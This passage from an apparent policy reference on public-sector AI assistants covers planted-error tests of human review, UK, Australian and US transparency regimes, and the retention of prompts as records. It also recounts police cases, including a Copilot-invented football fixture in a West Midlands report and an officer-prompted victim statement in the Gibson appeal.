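- A programmer can run code against automatic tests. This may help explain why a trial with more than 1,000 government technologists put the saving from coding assistants at 56 minutes a day, as reported by Markson (2025), in *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*.
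- Someone who asked an assistant to correct her own letter can look at just the changes, because she knows what she meant to say.

Output is easier to check when the product shows where its claims come from. In the cross-government trial, users who pointed a custom Copilot agent at a folder of documents found that it could not reliably identify exactly which ones it had used. A reader would then have to search the whole folder to check one sentence. Before buying a product, an agency could time staff as they verify ten of its claims.

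For work in which an omission would be serious, staff could also reverse the order. The caseworker reads the file and writes her own summary, then asks the assistant what she has left out. She can check any fact it suggests against the file. If it misses something, she is no worse off than without it, unless she read less carefully because she expected it to help. She saves little or no time, but her summary may be better.

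### A test with planted errors

The most direct way to measure human review is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Testers take correct outputs, insert errors into some of them, and pass the whole set to staff as part of their ordinary work. For complaint summaries, they might swap two people's names, alter a date, add a promise the council never made, or delete a sentence about mould in a child's bedroom.

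Agencies have to test under realistic conditions. Abbasi and colleagues warn that staff who have the power to override an AI system may be unable to do so because of a poor interface or too little time. They recommend acceptance tests in which typical users work through realistic scenarios. The agency needs to know how well staff check output on a busy Monday with 30 complaints waiting, which a test in a quiet room with nothing else to do would not show.

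The planted errors must also be rare. If one summary in four is wrong, reviewers will soon become suspicious and catch more errors than they normally would. A team that handles 2,000 summaries a month could plant 40 errors a month, or one in every 50 summaries, and would have 120 after three months.

Someone has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that staff miss before a manager acts on them. Staff should know that these tests happen, but not when, and the agency should promise not to use the results to discipline individuals, because reviewers who fear punishment might query everything. Testers should also count false alarms, since a reviewer who rejects every summary would catch all 120 errors but save no time.

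Suppose the council's staff catch 84 of the 120:

| Planted error | Number planted | Number caught |
|---|---|---|
| Two names swapped | 30 | 28 |
| Wrong date | 30 | 25 |
| Invented promise | 30 | 21 |
| Serious fact left out | 30 | 10 |

The overall detection rate of 70% is misleading if the assistant rarely swaps names. The council should apply the detection rate for each type of error to the errors the assistant actually makes. Suppose the experts who marked its summaries found that 4% leave out a serious fact, or 80 of the 2,000 each month. Staff caught only a third of the planted omissions, so they would miss about 53 of the 80, which is 2.7% of all the summaries. Using the overall rate, the council would expect staff to catch 56 and miss only 24, or 1.2%.

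The difference could decide whether the council approves this use. If the experts also found that 2% of the summaries staff write by hand leave out a serious fact, the first calculation would suggest that the assistant makes the service safer. The second shows that serious facts would be left out of more tenants' summaries than before.

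## Publishing what is in use

Tenants may not know that their council uses an AI assistant to summarise their complaints, even if the council has tested how often the summaries leave out something serious. Several governments now require public bodies to disclose the AI they use. The UK asks for a record of each tool that meets certain criteria, Australia for one statement from each organisation, and the US for a list of uses. Whether a record describes the tool or the use hardly matters for a narrow tool, which has only one use, but it matters for an assistant, which may have hundreds.

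### How the UK standard works

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) consists of a template for describing a tool and a repository on GOV.UK where anyone can read the completed records. The government published the first version in November 2021 and made the standard mandatory for central government in February 2024.

Each record has two tiers. Tier 1 is a short description for the general public, with a couple of sentences per question. Tier 2 has more detail for journalists, campaigners and other public bodies, including who is accountable for the tool, what any supplier did and what data the tool uses. The UK government's guidance for officials, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), uses the example of a fictional council that allocates secondary school places with an algorithm. In Tier 1, the council explains that the algorithm applies the published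 admissions criteria to every child, and that it was introduced to save work and reduce errors. Tier 2 would add the job title of the senior official responsible.

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires records to be published by all ministerial and non-ministerial departments, and by those arm's-length bodies that provide public services or routinely deal with the public. The rollout began with HMRC and 16 ministerial departments. For councils the standard is only a recommendation, so the housing officer's employer can use AI on complaints without publishing a record. Some councils publish records anyway, including Camden, which has one for a tool that identifies tenants who are falling behind on their rent.

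A department must publish a record if a tool passes either of two tests:

- it has a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect
- it interacts directly with the public

A tool can have significant influence even when a person makes the decision, as long as it meaningfully assists that person. This test is much easier to meet than the American "principal basis" test. A process has a public effect if, for instance, it changes someone's rights or their eligibility for a programme. The government also counts tools that process what people send in, such as applications or complaints. Models that only inform broad policy, such as a forecast of demand for a service, are usually not covered because they do not influence decisions about particular people.

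The same technology can therefore need a record in one office and not in another, as the policy's examples show:

| Technology | Needs a record | Does not need a record |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Summarises submissions from the public for officials who will make decisions | Individual officials use Copilot ad hoc to transcribe and summarise meetings |
| Chatbot | Answers the public on a government website | Answers staff who need IT support |
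| Text recognition | Digitises application forms | Digitises documents for an archive |
| Scheduling | Sets priorities for medical appointments | Sends internal diary invitations |

A record is due as soon as a tool reaches a pilot or beta stage, which matters for assistants because so many of them start as pilots. When a department retires a tool, it must mark the tool as retired in the record.

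The exemptions follow the Freedom of Information Act. To apply them, officials imagine that someone has requested a complete record under the Act. They should publish the whole record if they would release all of it. If they would black out some details, such as the data that a fraud detection tool relies on, they should remove those details or describe them more broadly. They should withhold the whole record only in the rare cases where they could not even confirm that the tool exists. The UK government warns departments against claiming commercial confidentiality too freely, and expects suppliers whose products affect the public to accept this level of openness.

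### When the first use becomes the second

Suppose an official in a transport department uses Copilot to write up her team's weekly meeting. Her department doesn't have to publish anything about this. Later, it consults the public about changes to bus passes and receives 400 replies. She pastes them into Copilot and asks for the main objections. Her director reads the summary and drops one of the changes. The product and licence are the same, but this second use closely resembles the policy's example of a language model that needs a record.

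The better reading of the policy is that the department owes the public a record, though the department could argue that it does not. Under the policy, an algorithmic tool "supports or solves a specific problem", and Copilot is not tied to a specific problem until someone enters a prompt. The policy also excludes "ad-hoc usage" of language models, which fairly describes an official trying out Copilot. But the government says it excludes meeting summaries because they involve no significant decision and no direct interaction with the public. That reason does not fit the 400 replies, however informally the official handled them.

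It is hard to see who would notice. Each department has a single point of contact who maps its tools and coordinates the records, but that person could find Copilot on the department's software list and see that the policy gives it as an example of a tool that needs no record. The official knows what she did with the replies but may never have heard of the ATRS, and her director may not know that Copilot wrote the summary.

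Treasury spending controls don't help much either. When a department seeks approval for certain digital spending, it must explain how it will meet the ATRS commitment if officials have rated the request as high-risk or important enough. According to the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), a department that answers "no" must explain why, but the answer "will not lead to an automatic rejection". The official with the 400 replies used a licence her department already had, so there was no spending request to review.

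The point of contact would be more likely to find such uses by starting with the correspondence the department receives. A department with 20,000 Copilot users might have only 50 processes that receive applications, complaints or consultation replies. The contact could ask the manager of each process every three months whether staff put any of that material into an assistant. Some managers would not know, but being asked would at least give them a reason to find out.

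The department would also have to decide whether the record should describe the tool or a particular use of it. The government's policy assumes one record per tool, but also makes the tool's use the main focus of the standard. A single record for Copilot would probably describe software that drafts and summarises text, which would mean little to someone who had replied to the consultation. A record for "summaries of consultation replies" could tell them what text the model was given, who relied on the summary and whether anyone read their reply in full.

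### What the repository contains

The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that the repository held 59 records in May 2025, and that officials had added 53 of them in the previous 12 months. Public bodies had therefore published only about six in the first two and a half years, for most of which the standard was voluntary. Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, an independent research project that collected every record, counted at least 136 from 73 public bodies by August 2026. Publication has clearly sped up since it became mandatory, but the bodies still averaged fewer than two records each, and none had more than six.

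The Government Digital Service's examples from 2025 all have a specific purpose, and none is a general assistant. They include a tool that suggests consular guidance to British people abroad, one that helps inspectors choose which MOT garages to visit, and the supercomputer behind the Met Office's weather forecasts. Tesseract's published totals are by organisation, not by type of tool, so they do not show whether any of the 136 records covers a general assistant. The template should no longer be an obstacle, since the version released in May 2025 is better suited to language models and off-the-shelf products.

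In February 2026 an MP or peer asked the technology department whether it kept a register of AI systems across government. The minister, Ian Murray, replied by describing the ATRS, according to Parallel Parliament. The ATRS repository is useful, but it is not a register of AI systems across government, because a department can give Copilot to all its staff and correctly conclude that most of their uses of it need no record.

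The Government Digital Service analysed the published records in March 2026 to see how well they increase public understanding and trust. Such an evaluation can improve existing records, but to find out how many are missing, a reviewer would have to sample decisions inside the departments and check whether AI had contributed to them.

### What hundreds of records would cost

Writing time is a poor explanation for the small number of records. According to the UK government's guidance, most teams take about three to five hours to write a record once they have the information. At that rate, all 136 records would have taken between about 400 and 700 hours to write, which is less than half a year's work for one person.

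Suppose a department finds 300 uses of its assistant that meet the tests. Writing 300 records would take 900 to 1,500 hours, which is most of a year for one person. The estimate excludes collecting information from operational teams and suppliers, and getting clearance from lawyers, press officers and senior managers. If that took another ten hours per record, the total would be 3,900 to 4,500 hours, or nearly three people for a year. The department would also have to update the records as uses and models changed.

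Publishing would take much less time than testing. An expert needs about 75 hours to mark 300 outputs for one use, so spending three to five hours writing the record would add 4% to 7% to that time. A department that has tested a use already has most of the information the record needs. Without testing, the record will be slow to complete, mainly because the department lacks that information.

Three hundred records would also be tiresome to read, and many would differ only in the team's name. The department could reasonably publish one record for each group of similar uses, such as all its summaries of consultation replies.

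### Australia's statements

Australia's policy requires a statement from each organisation about its use of AI in general, so organisations don't have to decide which tools need a record. The requirement took effect in February 2025 and covers non-corporate Commonwealth entities (broadly, the departments and agencies that are legally part of the Australian Government), with exceptions for defence and intelligence.

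For *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026), Pan, Gong and colleagues searched the websites of 173 entities for AI transparency statements in November 2025. They found 101 and could not find one for the other 72. They sorted all 2,923 sentences in the statements by subject.

Every statement covered compliance, and 92% mentioned some form of monitoring. About 74% covered effects on the public, and only 41% explained what the agency meant by AI. That definition can determine what an agency discloses. The tax office, for example, excludes analytics based on fixed rules. Pan and colleagues point out that an agency could use machine learning to derive such rules from data and then freeze them, so the rules could keep the model's errors without counting as AI.

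The statements are short, with a median of 498 words, but a reader would typically need some university education to follow them comfortably. The researchers also used GPT-5 to score the language, and none of the statements received credit for simple words. The scoring was strict, since GPT-5 flagged even words such as "assess" and "prepare". Other documents from the same departments scored almost as badly.

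Copilot is prominent in the statements, and "workplace productivity" is the most common use that agencies report. An organisation-wide statement can therefore reveal an assistant that would never appear in the UK's repository, but it reveals much less about what staff do with the assistant. Pan and colleagues distinguish *platform risk*, such as weak data security, from *task delegation risk*, which comes from giving the assistant a particular piece of work. An agency can manage much of the platform risk by choosing a supplier carefully and negotiating good terms, but it faces task delegation risk each time an employee asks Copilot to draft a policy or summarise a sensitive briefing.

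Agencies that deal with vulnerable people tend to emphasise what they do not do with AI. Services Australia, which pays benefits, states that it does not use AI to process claims and that people make final decisions. This is useful for claimants to know, but Pan and colleagues found that such statements generally lack detail about how people check the AI's work or how often they step in, so readers cannot tell whether human review is careful or a formality.

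A second group of researchers, at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), had trouble finding the statements. The centre reported in *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) that very few agencies provided the clear, direct link that the Digital Transformation Agency recommends. It also identified 30 entities that had no statement but might be covered by the policy, although the Digital Transformation Agency considers them out of scope.

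The counts of 72 and 30 could both be accurate. The two teams may have searched at different times and started from different lists, and Pan and colleagues accepted only documents with a recognisable title on the entity's own website. Still, two groups of specialists should not get such different counts for a public duty. ADM+S recommends an official list of the entities that must comply and a single place to publish the statements, which the UK already has. It also wants the government to consider consequences for agencies that do not comply, and to rewrite the standard so that agencies must give meaningful information to meet it.

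### American inventories

US federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since a 2020 executive order. OMB now expects an updated public inventory at least once a year. Of the three systems, the US one fits an assistant best, because an agency can list "summarising benefit appeals" separately from "drafting emails", even if staff use Copilot for both. However, agencies can still combine common uses into one entry.

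Agencies have often been slow or careless with their lists. In an early review of 23 civilian agencies, GAO recommended that 15 add required information and make their data follow the guidance. The Small Business Administration did not publish its first inventory until March 2026 (ExecutiveGov, *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases*, 2026).

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has received the closest scrutiny. In 2024 GAO found that the department did not check whether the uses on its AI list were AI, and that one of its two cybersecurity entries was not. The department's inspector general later found that it had initially left 66 uses out of its public reporting, including a facial recognition system at Immigration and Customs Enforcement, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

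In July 2026 the department updated its inventory, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the update with the January version. Some entries had improved. The department now named the supplier of a translation tool for immigration interviews and described its risks, but also revealed that the tool had been in use since June 2025, long before the inventory listed it as deployed. Other entries had lost detail. Customs and Border Protection decided that an identity app for travellers was not high-impact after all, gave no reason and deleted what it had written about the safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained that "the file gets thinner" whenever the department lowers its view of a system's risk.

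One deleted entry described AskTSA, a tool much like the assistants in this reference. In service since December 2024, it sorted questions from air travellers and summarised their concerns for the staff who answer them. The department removed the entry without explanation, so a traveller cannot tell whether the department stopped using the tool, replaced it with a general assistant or still uses it without reporting it.

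A complete entry can also be uninformative. In February 2026, GAO found that DHS's AI inventory contained the required information. In October, however, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that DHS and ICE had not met even the administration's minimal standards. They also concluded that the public could not assess the risks of specific systems from the inventory, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

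ICE officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to match faces and fingerprints. When asked in the app's entry about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, the department wrote, "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." An auditor who checks whether the department has filled in the field could accept that answer, but a critic could object that the entry gives no error rate, so someone the app has misidentified can't learn from it how often that happens. ICE also states that it does not test or evaluate the matching models itself.

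The department similarly classifies ELITE, which extracts addresses from records such as warrants, as not high-impact because it reports that officers check each lead before they act. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026), an opinion article, calls this kind of defence a fallacy. The disagreement would be easier to settle if the department published how often officers reject an address that ELITE suggests. A very low rejection rate could mean that the addresses are excellent or that officers rarely check them, and a test with planted errors could show which.

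### Which prompts and answers an agency must keep

A record of a tool describes what usually happens, but someone who wants to challenge a decision needs to know what happened in her own case, including what the official asked the assistant and what it answered. Whether she can find out depends first on whether anyone kept the exchange.

In August 2026 the US National Archives, which sets the rules for keeping federal records, issued its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* to every federal agency. Under the guidance, using AI does not in itself create a federal record. The agency has to consider whether its staff relied on the AI material in a decision, used it for official business, shared it or put it into one of the agency's systems.

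| Material | Likely to be a record | Likely not to be a record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Saved in an agency system, and shared or used for official purposes | Kept only for the employee's convenience |
| Answer | Saved in an agency system and used for official business | Never used |
| AI meeting notes | Sent to colleagues or used as the official minutes | Kept only as the employee's own reminder |
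| Log of an employee's use | Used by the agency in an investigation | Left in the AI system and never used |

In one of the guidance's scenarios, an employee asks an AI platform some early questions for a policy paper, then changes the paper's subject. She leaves the history switched on in case she needs it, but never uses or shares the answers, so they are probably not records. In another, a security team suspects an employee of misusing the agency's resources and saves a log of his AI use as evidence. The log becomes a record when the team saves it, although the same information was already in the system.

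There is a reasonable case for this approach. Agencies have never had to keep every rough note, and many prompts serve the same purpose. By May 2026, the government's discount deals alone had brought AI tools to more than 3.4 million users (Will, 2026, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*). Keeping all their prompts would create an enormous store of personal and confidential information, most of which would never help anyone.

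Much of the test depends on facts that only the employee knows. Suppose an official asks ChatGPT whether an applicant's explanation is credible, finds the answer persuasive and writes a refusal in her own words. She relied on the answer in a decision, which is one of the signs of a record. But if she never saved or shared it, nobody else would know there was anything to keep. The National Archives adds that an agency has not necessarily "received" material that is stored only on a supplier's platform. An agency could therefore reduce how many records it has to manage by not saving the exchanges in its own systems.

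Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies which fail to create records of their AI interactions effectively insulate their decision-making from oversight. Their concern is most convincing for decisions about individuals. The guidance gives a cautious agency grounds to keep more records, since an agency's records policies must protect the legal and financial rights of people affected by its actions, but each agency makes the initial judgement about its own material.

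A record may not last long either. Agencies can destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. In the disability appeal described earlier, the caseworker relied on a summary that left out the claimant's inability to stand for more than five minutes. If the agency treated that summary as intermediary, it could delete it once the caseworker had written her decision. The claimant would still have the medical report and the refusal, but not the summary that would explain how one led to the other. An agency could prevent this by requiring that any AI summary used in a decision about a person stay in the case file, with its prompt, for as long as the decision itself.

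Other American rules go further. The US Army requires its system owners to capture and manage records from AI tools, including users' prompts, according to ExecutiveGov. The UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* explains that North Carolina officials can destroy prompts and AI-generated records only when an approved retention schedule allows it.

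Chat records released by public bodies have revealed information that no transparency statement or inventory entry would have. Reporters used Washington State's public records law to obtain ChatGPT conversations from two cities. They found that half of a letter from the mayor of Bellingham, asking the state to fund a Native American tribe, had come word for word from ChatGPT. They also uncovered alleged bid-rigging. Media lawyer Steve Zansberg describes both cases in *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026), an article republished by the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition.

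Zansberg also describes several refusals. The US housing department withheld prompts and answers that officials had used to develop policy, saying they were part of its internal deliberations. Colorado Springs gave a similar reason for refusing to release its mayor's conversations with a chatbot. Two senior House Democrats are also pressing for records of the president's use of AI, Dille (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records*.

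As of September 2026, no court had published a decision on whether freedom of information laws cover officials' conversations with chatbots. A judge who rules that they do could order the housing department to release its prompts, but only if the department still has them.

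## Police forces and courts

Many police forces and courts now have generic policies on AI use. These usually list the approved products, prohibit the use of certain kinds of data and require staff to check every answer. Some also require staff to disclose when they have used AI. West Midlands Police had a Copilot policy by September 2025, but a nonexistent football match from Copilot's output still appeared in an intelligence report the following month.

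### What the policies require

Derbyshire Constabulary approved Copilot in May 2025 for tasks such as drafting reports and summarising information, according to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026). Officers were not to enter operational, sensitive or personal data. This condition addresses data protection, but it also rules out using Copilot for most police work, since even a burglary report names the householder. An officer can ask Copilot to tidy up a training plan, but she would have to break the rule to get its help with a case.

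Surrey Police (2026) apply their policy to AI that the force designs, develops or buys, and to the use of tools such as ChatGPT, including free chatbots. Suppliers should also follow the policy when they work on the force's systems and data.

Some forces have taken a while to finish their AI policies. Avon and Somerset Police said in reply to one freedom of information request that it held only drafts of a general AI policy and a Copilot Chat policy. In reply to another, the force listed a 14-page acceptable use policy for Copilot Chat, dated January 2026, and a three-page guide on the intranet.

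Rule 10.430, which California's Judicial Council adopted in July 2025, required every court in the state that did not ban generative AI to adopt a use policy by 15 December 2025. At a minimum, the policy must forbid people to enter confidential or other non-public information into public AI systems, and require them to take reasonable steps to verify AI output and correct any errors. Disclosure is mandatory only when a work provided to the public consists entirely of AI output, so a clerk who rewrites one sentence of an AI-written notice could reasonably conclude that she need not mention the AI.

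A rule to check every output also leaves open what counts as checking. A busy officer might think it enough to reread the answer and see whether it sounds right, without looking for an independent source.

### The match that never happened

The Birmingham football club Aston Villa was due to host Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli club, on 6 November 2025. Birmingham City Council takes advice on such events from a Safety Advisory Group, which relies heavily on West Midlands Police to describe the risks. In the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), MPs accepted that the risk at this match was real and described intelligence from early September that some local people were being urged to "arm themselves".

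The force at first expected away fans to attend, but changed its mind after a video meeting on 1 October with Dutch commanders, who had policed serious disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. Nobody recorded the meeting. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the chief inspector who attended took notes by hand, put them into an email that he sent on 9 October, and then threw the notes away.

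The force briefed the advisory group in person on 7 October. Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, examined the force's evidence at the Home Secretary's request and found the briefing broadly accurate (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*). On 9 October, the group's chair asked the force for a "slightly more clear rationale". The officer in overall command replied the next day with a letter about Amsterdam that contained several false or unbalanced statements. The Home Affairs Committee now understands that some of the letter's information came from an AI search.

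On 16 October, after another oral briefing, the group advised that no away fans should attend. The Prime Minister publicly called this the wrong decision. The group arranged to meet again on 24 October for what its chair described as "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", and asked for the police evidence in writing.

The written report stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. But West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that day, as Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told MPs in evidence quoted in Commsrisk's *When Hallucinogenic AI Costs You Your Job*. Someone at the force had got the fixture from Copilot. Cooke does not reproduce the prompt, so it is unclear whether the person asked for Maccabi's last British match or for something broader.

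The group had advised a ban eight days before it received this report, so it cannot have based its original decision on reading about West Ham. Cooke thinks, though, that the commanders would already have had the report's inaccuracies in mind when they decided what to recommend. The false claims in the letter of 10 October may have mattered more, because the group's chair received them before the decision.

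### The denials

Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, told MPs on 1 December that the West Ham error came from "social media scraping". Asked whether the force had done an AI search, he replied, "No, not at all." On 6 January he said, "We do not use AI," and added that officers had found the match by googling. Another interviewee told Cooke's inspectors that the source was Copilot and called the error "an AI hallucination".

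Guildford corrected his evidence in a letter dated 12 January 2026 and apologised. The committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled it, since nobody had told him about Copilot before the second hearing. But others in the force had known by then, and MPs had asked him about AI five weeks earlier. The MPs criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". The Home Secretary said she had no confidence in him, and he retired within days.

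The force also had its own evidence that it used AI. On 17 September 2025 an independent ethics panel asked how the force would handle access to Copilot and whether it would train officers. An assistant chief constable replied that the force already had a policy on access and permissible uses, according to minutes obtained by The JC, a Jewish newspaper. He said the force was still working out its training needs and warned that training everyone would be expensive. Because of the tool's cost, it would go to office-based support staff and not to frontline officers.

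### The other errors in the report

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report, and the invented match was only the first.

| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers in Amsterdam | They deployed 1,200, and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
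| More than 200 visiting fans had links to the Israeli military | The force had merged several sources and presented the result as fact |
| 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted some individuals, but there was no significant disorder outside the city centre |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentioned one alleged assault on one driver |
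| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Cooke traces only the West Ham match to Copilot. The committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also began with a Copilot query, but it did not say exactly which ones. AI may therefore have contributed more to the report than the West Ham error.

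Even so, most of the report's problems had little to do with AI. The force had official Dutch reports that contradicted its claim about the river. It spoke only to Dutch police, although Maccabi had played elsewhere in Europe more recently. It failed to consult Birmingham's Jewish community before recommending a ban, then wrongly told the advisory group that it had. It also left sensitive intelligence in a document that someone leaked to the press. Cooke said confirmation bias led the force to exaggerate the threat from Maccabi fans, but he found no evidence that antisemitism had influenced its recommendation.

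Copilot probably made the confirmation bias worse. An officer who already believes a club's fans are dangerous has little reason to doubt an answer that adds to their history of trouble. But the same officers also misread documents written by people, so a force that fixed only its use of AI could make the same mistake about the next match.

### Which check would have caught the match

The usual checks on a supplier would not have helped. Copilot could have been fully secure, and a data protection assessment would have revealed no problem because a question about a club's fixtures involves no personal data.

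The Copilot policy did not help either. The committee saw evidence that the use was unauthorised, so the force had set a limit and someone exceeded it. That person may not have known about the limit, because the force had not yet decided what training to give.

A risk assessment of using Copilot for background research in intelligence reports might have prevented the error, because an assessor could have required a link to an independent source for every fact. A researcher who spent a few minutes looking for a report of the West Ham match would have found none, or found one about Olympiacos. Cooke does not mention any such assessment.

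The force's existing process for assessing intelligence, which had nothing to do with AI, was the check most likely to have caught the error. The chief inspector told MPs that *information* is anything that might inform a decision, while *intelligence* is information that someone has assessed. Cooke found that some of the report's content had not passed through the force's intelligence structure, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had not helped to prepare the report. The match was still unassessed information when it went into the report, and the advisory group had no way of knowing that.

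An ordinary follow-up call would also have exposed the error. Lord Mann pointed out that if Maccabi had played in London two years earlier, a proper intelligence report would have involved asking the Metropolitan Police how the fans behaved. The force would have replied that there had been no match. Nobody noticed, which suggests that the fixture was included to add weight to the report and that nobody had tried to learn anything from it.

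If the Copilot material had been labelled, the commander who approved the report would have known to check those sentences carefully, and Guildford might not have told Parliament something false.

TechSpot describes a more obvious error in Utah, where software that drafts police reports from body-camera audio picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background and wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. Someone noticed before the officer submitted the report. A false reference to a European football match on a plausible date is harder to catch because it looks like any other line in an intelligence report.

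### Turning Copilot off

Scott Green became acting chief constable in January 2026 and suspended Copilot across the force on his first day or soon after. The JC reported that he told a public meeting Copilot would stay off until he was satisfied about what had happened and the force had guidelines and better oversight. The force had told its ethics panel four months earlier that it already had a policy, so he presumably meant better guidelines.

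Suspension is a sensible first response when nobody knows how far a problem extends, but it is less effective against this error because AI answers also appear in ordinary search results. Solicitors Journal's *AI under the radar* cites Google's AI-generated overviews and the Copilot features in Microsoft's Edge browser as AI that staff use without oversight or training. A researcher barred from using Copilot could type the same question into Google and get an AI summary above the links. Requiring an independent source for every fact would cover both tools.

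The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates the most serious complaints about the police, opened an investigation that month. According to IOPC (2026), the force referred a senior officer and a staff member over its use of AI. By late August, investigators had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence, and the IOPC had told five people, including Guildford, that it was investigating their conduct. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and then did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. It is also investigating senior officers over the accuracy and balance of the report. The IOPC has stressed that these allegations may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

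### The Derbyshire allegations

The IOPC is investigating a Derbyshire detective who allegedly used Copilot during criminal investigations to form policy decisions, assess and manage risk, and justify decisions, according to TechSpot, which cites the BBC. The detective also allegedly entered sensitive operational and personal information. The force referred the matter on 23 June 2026 after an internal review, and the IOPC began its investigation in August. The detective has received a notice of alleged gross misconduct, but there have been no findings.

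The investigators are looking at the detective's use of Copilot between May 2025, when the force approved it, and June 2026. If the allegations are true, the force took up to 13 months to notice. Its policy banned entering the case details the detective is accused of entering, but such a ban works only if someone checks what staff enter.

The allegation about justifying decisions raises a harder problem. In a serious investigation, a detective records each important decision and the reasons for it, so that a supervisor or court can later see her reasoning. An AI assistant can write convincing reasons for almost any decision, including one she has already made for bad reasons. A supervisor would find the record clearer than most and have no cause to question it.

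This appears to be separate from an earlier criminal investigation of a Derbyshire officer, though neither officer has been named. Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) reported in June that the officer in the earlier case had allegedly perverted the course of justice by using AI to create evidence in several cases. The force had removed the officer from frontline duties and had made no arrests. V2 Radio's *Derbyshire police officer investigated for using AI to 'create evidence'* (2026) reported that the Crown Prosecution Service was contacting defence teams and courts that the alleged conduct might have affected. If an AI-written document turns out to be unreliable, every case in which the same officer used the tool may need to be reopened.

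### A statement written to make a judge weep

In September 2026 the Court of Appeal gave judgment in the case of Jerome Gibson, who had received 44 months in prison after pleading guilty to offences that included causing grievous bodily harm and threatening someone with a blade. At the sentencing hearing, prosecutors relied on a victim personal statement, in which a victim tells the court how a crime has affected them. A police officer had produced the statement with Copilot, and there was no doubt about what the officer had asked it to do.

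*AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes how an officer used Copilot to write a victim personal statement (VPS). The officer uploaded the transcript of the victim's interview and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible". The officer also quoted the sentencing guideline, told Copilot to make the statement meet the higher category of harm, and asked for "the most tear‑jerking VPS to make a judge or reader weep". Gibson used this as one of his grounds when he sought permission to appeal. Kaye, apparently referring to the same case, reports that the courts rejected the sentence.

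The statement drew on what the victim had said, so a reviewer checking it against the transcript for invented facts might have passed it. But its purpose was wrong. The court needs the victim's own account to judge how much harm the offender did, and this officer had worked backwards from the sentence he or she wanted the court to impose. A policy that tells officers to check for errors does not address this, because the officer got the intended result.

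The court could see what had happened because the prompt survived. If the officer had typed it into a private chatbot and deleted the conversation, the judges would have had only the unusually moving statement itself. Police forces that allow AI in any work involving evidence therefore have a strong reason to keep the prompts with the case file. California has a similar rule for police reports. Under a state law signed in October 2025, police must disclose in the report that it was written with AI, and they must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report.

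### National guidance and PoliceAI

Police chiefs in England, Wales and Northern Ireland agreed in their 2023 Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence in Policing that forces' use of AI should be lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust. These aims are reasonable, but officers also need specific rules, such as whether they may paste a witness's words into Copilot. The College of Policing's training now addresses this by forbidding AI witness statements without specific approval. Forces have also had to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including preparing court statements. Thorne (2026), in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI in court cases*, links the pause to concerns about using commercial AI systems where accuracy and provenance matter. This pause is much narrower than the general one that Relins and Birks proposed.

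PoliceAI, the new national centre, launched in the same week that the criminal investigation in Derbyshire became public. In January 2026, the government had promised £115 million over three years to develop, test and roll out AI tools, including money for the centre, as part of its police reforms. That money could pay for testing that individual forces cannot afford. A national list of tested uses would help a constable more than six principles.

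PoliceAI's power over a force that ignores its advice is less clear, because chief constables are operationally independent. The inspectorate inspects forces, the IOPC investigates officers, and only a court can exclude evidence. In the West Midlands, Derbyshire and Gibson cases, these bodies acted after someone had used the AI output. PoliceAI is better placed to act beforehand, and its strongest means may be to provide a tested tool that works well, so that forces have less reason to let staff improvise with Copilot.

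The public also has fewer ways to find out what police forces use, because the ATRS does not bind them. A defendant will usually learn that an AI tool was used only if prosecutors disclose it or, as in Gibson's case, the defence uncovers its use independently.

### Portland and the gap in American rules

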